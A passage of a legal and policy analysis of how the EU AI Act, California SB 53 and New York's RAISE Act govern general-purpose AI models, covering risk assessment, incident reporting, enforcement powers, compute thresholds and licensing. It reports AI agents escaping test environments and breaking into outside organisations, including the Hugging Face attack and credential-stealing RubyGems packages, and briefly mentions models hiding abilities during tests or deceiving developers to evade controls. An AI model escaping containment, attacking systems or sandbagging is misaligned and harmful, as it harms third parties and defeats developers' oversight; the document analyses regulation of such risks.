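Testing must reveal what determined users could do with the model, so the testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against the model hiding its abilities during a test. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

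The provider's central decision is whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the results with the criteria in its own framework, allowing a safety margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add protections, and repeat the assessment. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give only vetted customers access at first. It must also protect the model from theft, including attempts by a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

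The provider then writes a model report and should submit it to the AI Office by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen model answers from each relevant test. The provider must update the report when circumstances change, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

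The public gets much less. A provider publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information, and the applicant has no right to see what isn't published.

After release, the provider has to watch for serious incidents and report them. Its deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved:

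- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. An analysis of the cause can follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

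The AI Office counts as a forum under Bovens's definition of accountability because it can question the provider, judge its answers and, since August 2026, impose fines. But the provider makes every judgement before release, including how much risk is acceptable.

### Which harms count

Providers that follow the chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
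- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making important decisions.

The provider must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, drawing on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Non-discrimination is only one of many examples of what might fall under these types, alongside privacy and the environment. "Discriminatory bias" is also on a long list of model tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk.

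So a provider has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. To count as systemic, a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and be specific to high-impact capabilities. The applicant's problem could meet the first two conditions if many employers used screening products with the same flaw. It would probably fail the third, because a much older and weaker model, or even a spreadsheet, could penalise career gaps.

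A provider could, however, reasonably count hiring bias as a systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach as well as its effects on fundamental rights, and the chapter's list of relevant capabilities includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Employers may also trust an advanced model with decisions they would never have left to a weaker one. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, and that reading would exclude the applicant's case.

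Even if the provider included this risk, the requirements would be looser. The provider must define measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, but it can use different criteria for any other risk if it considers tiers unsuitable.

Incident reporting is more promising. A penalty for career gaps may fall more heavily on women, who take more of these breaks to care for children, and EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in recruitment. If the employer broke that law because of the model's scores, the provider may have to report the breach within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, even if it never treated discrimination as a systemic risk. It would have to describe the affected group and, eventually, the cause. But the provider may not hear of the breach, because the applicant cannot see a pattern and the employer may not have noticed one. Reporting becomes realistic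 once someone else, such as an equality body or a journalist, has found the discrimination.

The Act addresses recruitment in a different part. It classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk, and those rules mainly bind the companies that make or use the screening product. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The duties on model providers kept their original timetable. Until December 2027, EU law requires the company behind the model to assess whether the model could help make a nerve agent, but the AI Act's main requirements for the product that scored the applicant do not apply.

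### Providers assess themselves

Self-assessment draws on the provider's own knowledge, but it leaves the decision with a company that earns money by releasing the model. Shavell's analysis of liability explains why such a company might take too few precautions, and a duty to write down its reasoning does not remove that incentive.

The chapter has some protections against this. One way for a provider to meet the requirement on internal responsibilities involves giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The provider must also normally bring in outside evaluators. The random examples in the model report make it harder to show the AI Office only favourable results. The provider also states in advance what would undermine its safety argument, which gives the AI Office specific conditions to check for later.

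A provider can skip outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk if it can treat the model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests and show no sign of greater risk. The earlier model can be one released before July 2025 that never went through the full process, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to doubt its safety. This exception avoids needless repetition when a company releases a smaller version of an existing model, but it also means that some new models are compared with one that nobody assessed under these rules.

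Much depends on whether the AI Office can examine what it receives. When the Commission published the Code, the chapter's chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier because of constant deadlines. The AI Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions providers and asks them to improve. This could work well with a few cooperative companies, but the dialogues are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have led a provider to delay a model or change its view of a risk.

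The ineffective quality checks at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals are a reason for caution. A full set of frameworks and reports would show that providers had followed the process. To find out whether the process made models safer, someone would have to compare the reports with what happened after release.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the whole law does not apply to such models. The exemption lets researchers experiment without filing a report on every attempt. It becomes a problem if an unreleased model can cause harm, or if a company keeps its strongest model for its own use.

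The exemption for unreleased models is limited. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. Some lawyers argue that the provider of a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, although the rules can be enforced only after launch. The European Commission says that the rules also apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A provider that screened its own job applicants with an unreleased model would therefore probably lose the exemption, but one that used the model only to speed up its own research might keep it.

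This question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

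OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. LawAI thinks the clearest legal reason for doing so was that the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model that OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The law covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly, so Sol's involvement could make the whole event reportable, including what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report anything.

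### Whether a digital break-in is a serious incident

The Hugging Face case also revealed a gap in the definition of "serious incident". Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning finished products, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

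LawAI finds that only one of these, harm to property, could plausibly fit. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information pointed to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. But "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the definition would not require a company to report that its AI had broken into another company's computers.

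The Commission's guidelines and the Code both fill the gap by making serious cybersecurity breaches reportable, and the Code sets a five-day deadline, but neither binds a court. Their examples include a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, so LawAI argues that they should also cover cases where the model is the attacker. It finds this reading persuasive because reporting is meant to tell regulators about risks they would otherwise miss.

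OpenAI's conduct in another case suggests that companies may read the duty more narrowly. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The legal uncertainty may at least partly explain the difference, but OpenAI has not made its reasons public.

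LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that the reporting duty covers attacks by models, and to extend it to near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report a problem can be protected from sanctions. This would probably produce more reports but sometimes shield a careless company from sanctions.

### What the amount of computing can measure

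A computing threshold is practical because a company can calculate its figure before training starts, and that figure is harder to dispute than a model's capabilities. In 2024 only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The chapter's chairs wrote their text for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

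Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update.

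A higher threshold would free weaker models from unnecessary duties, but it would worsen a second problem. As training methods improve, companies need less computing to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^25 in about two years.

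Which problem matters more depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise as those models advance. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing power to produce, because the ability remains just as dangerous.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the second problem already affects some laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worried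 about what it means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

A model can be under 10^26 and still far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's statement therefore does not show that any leading model has escaped the Act, though it does show that a threshold of 10^26 leaves little margin.

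Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability. The AI Act already lets the Commission use benchmarks and other indicators, and designating models individually may work better for those that are powerful but cheap to train.

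### California and New York

Two American states have similar but lighter laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's version. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
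|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report to the AI Office | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report incidents | Publish safety protocols; report incidents |
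| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The Commission | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws emphasize publication more. A large developer in California must publish its safety framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare its promises with its conduct. The framework still contains the company's own view of how much risk is acceptable. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports.

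A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be well over the EU's threshold but just under the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 requires incident reports only when a model above its threshold is involved, so a company could be a large frontier developer because of one model and still have no duty to report an incident involving a model below the threshold. LawAI recommends that the duty cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

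California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrower than the EU's. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers actual harm from catastrophic risks, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under any of these categories. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to report only the date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

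Neither state's law would help the rejected applicant. Discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, and neither law gives an affected person a right to sue.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Congress considered a moratorium on them in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal state laws on its own. California has since moved to strengthen SB 53. After the Hugging Face attack, a state executive order directed officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control.

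## Regulators' powers to inspect and restrict models

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model decides for itself whether the model's risks are acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to check that decision and act against a provider that got it wrong. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. National authorities that supervise AI products can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work.

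This may give the rejected job applicant an indirect route to the model's provider. A national authority investigating the screening product could ask the Commission to find out what the provider knows about career gaps. However, the authority is not required to make that request, and the Commission can refuse it.

### From a question to a fine

The powers form a rough sequence, although the Commission can skip steps.

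| Step | What can start it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the scientific panel gives good reasons for wanting it | Supply documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | The information was insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give inspectors access |
| Requested measures | The Commission finds them necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | Comply with its duties or reduce the risk |
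| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Limit access to the model or take it off the market |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal at an earlier step | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

As a first step, the European Commission can request information from a model provider without suspecting wrongdoing. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it ask for the documentation that providers must already keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

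According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's answers do not establish whether it complies. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it suspects no breach. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members. An alert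 allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider meet its general duties (such as keeping documentation), reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. It must evaluate the model first only when it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request a recall without an evaluation, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

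Before any of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and drop the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A settlement may fix a problem much sooner than a contested case would, but it leaves no finding for others to rely on, including people the model has already harmed.

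The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined over €9 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows up to 6%. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing access as for breaking a safety duty, so a provider cannot count on a smaller fine by hiding evidence. The amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

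### What inspectors can reach

The AI Act itself mentions access to a model through its ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, inspectors may get:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour;
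- its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it;
- internal access, up to and including everything the provider's employees can reach;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model.

The Commission's decision must specify what access the Commission wants and by when. It can also set a minimum speed for that access, which matters because a test may involve many thousands of questions. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

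Inspectors can answer some questions with ordinary access to a model. For example, to find out whether the model behind the screening product penalises career gaps, they could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap and compare the scores. Deeper access is more useful for finding the cause of a penalty, or for testing a model without the safeguards the provider has put around it.

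The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the provider might work out from their questions what they were looking for and prepare the model or its own explanations. But without these logs, the provider has no record of its own with which to dispute the results.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as any contracts with that or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

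In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the law. This power is the closest the EU rules come to stopping a release in advance, but it depends on the Commission learning of the danger in time. A provider might also challenge the power in court on the grounds that lawmakers never granted it, since it appears in the Commission's own implementing regulation and not in the Act's articles on inspections, measures and fines.

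### Who gets a hearing

Most of the procedural rights belong to the provider. Article 94 gives it the rights that companies have under the EU's general law on checking products. If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes.

The provider then receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read the rest of the file in full, on condition that they do not pass it on. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

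A downstream provider has one right of its own. If its complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must let it give its views before closing them without a fine. The software firm in the hiring example could use this right if the model's provider had withheld information the firm needed to build a fair product. If the firm had not complained, the implementing regulation would give it no say, even over a recall of the model its product runs on.

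The regulation gives affected persons no role. It mentions "natural persons" mainly as people who may have supplied documents and want to protect confidential information in them. Members of the public can use the AI Office's complaint tool, but the regulation does not entitle them to a hearing, access to the file or a reasoned reply. It also does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, so if the AI Office did examine how the model treats career gaps, the applicant might never find out.

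Some of this imbalance is justified, because the provider is the one facing a fine that could run to billions of euros, and an inspector's notes on how to get round a model's safeguards should not be public. But neither reason justifies giving a software firm a say before a case closes and denying one to a group of rejected applicants with evidence of discrimination.

The procedure can also be slow. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

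### The breaches of summer 2026

The first serious test of these powers came just as they took effect. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, which lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company it had hired to help with testing, which had given the models internet access. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

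OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. At that point the Commission could ask questions but not yet compel answers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then. The requests covered security, independent testing, monitoring after release and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

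On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told journalists that it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on losses of control over models.

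Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Office's questions to leading providers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

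On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still studying the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still at the first step with both companies.

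This is a normal pace for the EU. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of the main duties taking effect in 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they still made platforms take the law more seriously. Early cases may have the same effect on AI companies, though outsiders can check a platform's transparency reports much more easily than an AI company's test environment.

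### Why a review right could not have helped

A right to individual review applies to decisions about a person, such as whether to give them a loan or a job. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into organisations' computers, so there was no such decision for anyone to contest. Human review also could not have undone the break-ins, as it can a rejected application. If the agents had read someone's personal data, that person might have had other claims under the GDPR, but a right to human review of an automated decision would have been irrelevant.

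A more secure test environment could have prevented the breaches, and only the provider and its contractors could have built one. The breaches are therefore a much stronger case for overseeing providers than the hiring example, where the employer and the software firm can also correct mistakes.

When the breaches took place, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's Code of Practice, and their legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year. The Commission could not yet enforce those duties, so the breaches show at most that unenforced duties were not enough, and they are not evidence that the EU's version of advance oversight works. Whether the Commission's new powers improve matters depends on whether they apply to testing at all.

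### Can the Act reach a model under test?

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover agents that escape during testing, because it exempts unreleased models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is a stretch to count such an escape as putting an agent into service.

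A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it could enforce the Act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's statement to Soares went further, saying that providers' duties cover a model's entire life, starting with its first large training run. The two positions are compatible if a provider has duties during testing but the Commission enforces them only after something has gone wrong. That would still be a considerable concession, because the Commission could act against an unsafe test environment only after a model had left it, even though the provider's duty applied beforehand.

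Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. That makes it awkward to apply to a model that caused damage without ever being for sale. The Commission's position is probably easier to defend in OpenAI's case, because the Hugging Face incident also involved the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

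Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest measure may not suit the problem, because withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin also told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model concerned and moved on to another. Pandit would prefer the regulator to specify the precautions it could demand, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. The Act could allow this as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation by the AI Office had raised a serious and substantiated concern.

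The Commission could impose a fine without an evaluation, but it would have to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. Neither company appears to have wanted its agents to attack anyone, so a case would probably depend on negligence and whether the precautions were reasonable given what each company knew about its models. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A case on that basis would focus on the decisions that made the escape possible rather than the escape itself, but the Commission would still face the dispute over the exemption.

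### Staff, skills and information

Few people are available to do this work. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen replied to a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most of the unit had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was hiring another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

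According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 newcomers were additional to the 40 people in the safety unit, the total would be around 80, half the recommended number. The comparison is rough, since Pour Demain's figure may include work that other units do and is a recommendation rather than a measured need. If the Office supervised ten providers of the most advanced models, the 40 people in the safety unit would amount to four per provider. Those four would have to read the provider's risk reports, follow up incidents, run tests and respond to its lawyers if the Office pursued a fine.

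Outside experts could fill some of the gap, but Christoph notes that even fewer people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models independently, and the independence criteria exclude some of them. People usually learn to test such models by working for the companies that make them, as employees or contractors. Irregular, for example, has relevant experience because Anthropic hired it, but that contract would count against it in an inspection of any provider. The Commission can either accept experts with some recent ties to the industry or rely on people with less practice.

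Even with more staff, the Office would still depend on the companies it inspects for information. It got its information on the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Office was also in contact with OpenAI about the RubyGems attack, which the company had not formally reported. According to Euronews, the scientific panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. The Office can use its power to demand information only if it knows enough about an incident to ask.

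Testing the model directly solves part of this problem, since inspectors no longer have to rely on the provider's account of what the model can do. It is less useful for reconstructing how a company ran an experiment months earlier, which may matter more in the present cases. The Office needs internal records and witnesses for that. Fortune reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, and the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Fines for misleading answers give companies another reason to be honest, provided that someone can detect such answers.

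The drivers who complained about Uber knew what had happened to them and which company had done it. People who are harmed by a general-purpose model often know neither, so the AI Office will probably receive far fewer useful complaints from them.

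## Licences before training or release

The AI Office often learns of a problem from the provider after it has occurred. Under licensing, training or releasing a model without the authority's approval would be unlawful, so the provider would have to go to the authority first.

### How a licence differs from a duty to assess risk

A licensing law has to settle five things:

- what triggers the requirement, such as an amount of training computing or a use like recruitment;
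- what the applicant must prove;
- who decides, and whether they look only at safety or weigh the risks against the benefits;
- what conditions the licence carries, such as monitoring or limits on who may use the model;
- when the authority can suspend or withdraw it.

Existing regulators require approval at different stages. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on three American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another licence to operate it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from early research through clinical trials to review, and monitors it after it goes on sale.

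For a general-purpose model, a permit to train would resemble the reactor's construction permit, and a licence to release would resemble its operating licence. An authority deciding whether to permit training cannot yet test the model, so it has to judge the company's plans, its security and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do. Before release, the authority can test the model itself.

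The EU's duty to assess risk also applies before release, but the provider decides whether to release the model. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that has more than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and the best tests can only place the chance between 0.1% and 3%. A provider that estimates the chance at 0.5% can release the model, and a regulator that wants to stop it has to show that the provider is wrong. Under licensing, the same evidence would keep the model off the market, because the provider cannot show that the chance is below 1%. The burden of proof therefore matters most when people know little about a model.

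A power to block releases falls between the two. The provider may release a model unless the government forbids it. The Commission's power to restrict models works this way, as do several proposals that their supporters or critics call licensing.

### Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, by the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), makes the most detailed case for licensing as protection for individuals. They think regulators rely too much on penalties after harm, which large companies can treat as a cost of doing business. Late intervention can also cause harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, which distressed some people who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale consider the orders justified but argue that checks before launch would have spared the authority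 from choosing between harm from the systems and harm from banning them.

A provider would have to show that its system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale do not define the five one by one, but their discussion of the GDPR's principles suggests what each would mean. For the product that screened the job applicant in the earlier example, the software firm would have to show roughly that:

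- the product keeps CVs safe from attackers;
- it does not disadvantage people because of their sex, ethnicity or other protected characteristics;
- its data are correct, and its scores really do identify suitable candidates;
- it uses only information that is relevant to the job, which would exclude an applicant's religion or the chance that they will take maternity leave;
- people can contest its results and get errors corrected.

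The evidence would go into a "justification", which is more demanding than an explanation. An explanation might reveal that the product deducted ten points for a career gap. To justify the deduction, the firm would have to name the standard the deduction should meet, such as fairness, and prove that it meets it. Malgieri and Pasquale want the firm or the authority to publish the justification, or at least a summary, so that people can use it to contest decisions, complain to regulators or sue. In this respect the licence would strengthen the right to individual review, because an applicant who knew that the firm had promised to ignore career gaps could check a rejection against that promise.

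In an earlier version, set out in *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), the developer first assesses its own system and certifies the result. If the assessment finds a high risk, the developer must also apply to a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, for approval. This leaves a gap, because a developer that wrongly rates its system as low-risk never applies.

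Both versions would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. The 2023 article suggests that the requirement could, for example, apply to systems that are used by or affect more than a million people. That would spare most small firms, but it fits poorly with the aim of checking systems in advance, since a new product would reach a million people before anyone had to justify it. Malgieri and Pasquale also recognise that a small company, such as a start-up that scores students, can do serious harm, so they prefer lighter duties for small firms to a full exemption.

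They intend licensing to complement the remedies that regulators and courts provide after harm occurs. A company can promise to meet a standard, get its licence and then neglect the standard, so they would add regular audits or renewals. They compare renewal to checking that older drivers can still see well enough to drive.

Europe has some experience with this approach. Before the GDPR, Italian law required the data protection authority's approval for processing sensitive data, and French law required it for certain high-risk uses, including some automated decisions about people's economic and social conditions. Malgieri and Pasquale cite these laws as precedents but give no evidence of how well they worked. The GDPR has no general requirement for such approval. Its preamble describes even the lighter duty to notify authorities of data processing as costly and not always helpful in protecting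 people.

### A model with no fixed use

Malgieri and Pasquale wrote their criteria for high-risk uses, and most of the criteria make sense only once someone has chosen a use. In one of their examples, researchers studied people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease and found tiny tremors in their earlier mouse movements that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to use this finding for early diagnosis, but would not license companies to discriminate with it. The technology is the same in both cases, so the licence has to depend on who uses it and why.

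A general-purpose model may be used to screen CVs, write software and answer medical questions. A regulator could test the model's security and ask whether the provider can correct faults, whatever the model is used for. But the regulator could not say whether the model is accurate without specifying the task, or appropriate without specifying the purpose. Even non-discrimination depends on context, since a career gap may matter in one job but not in another.

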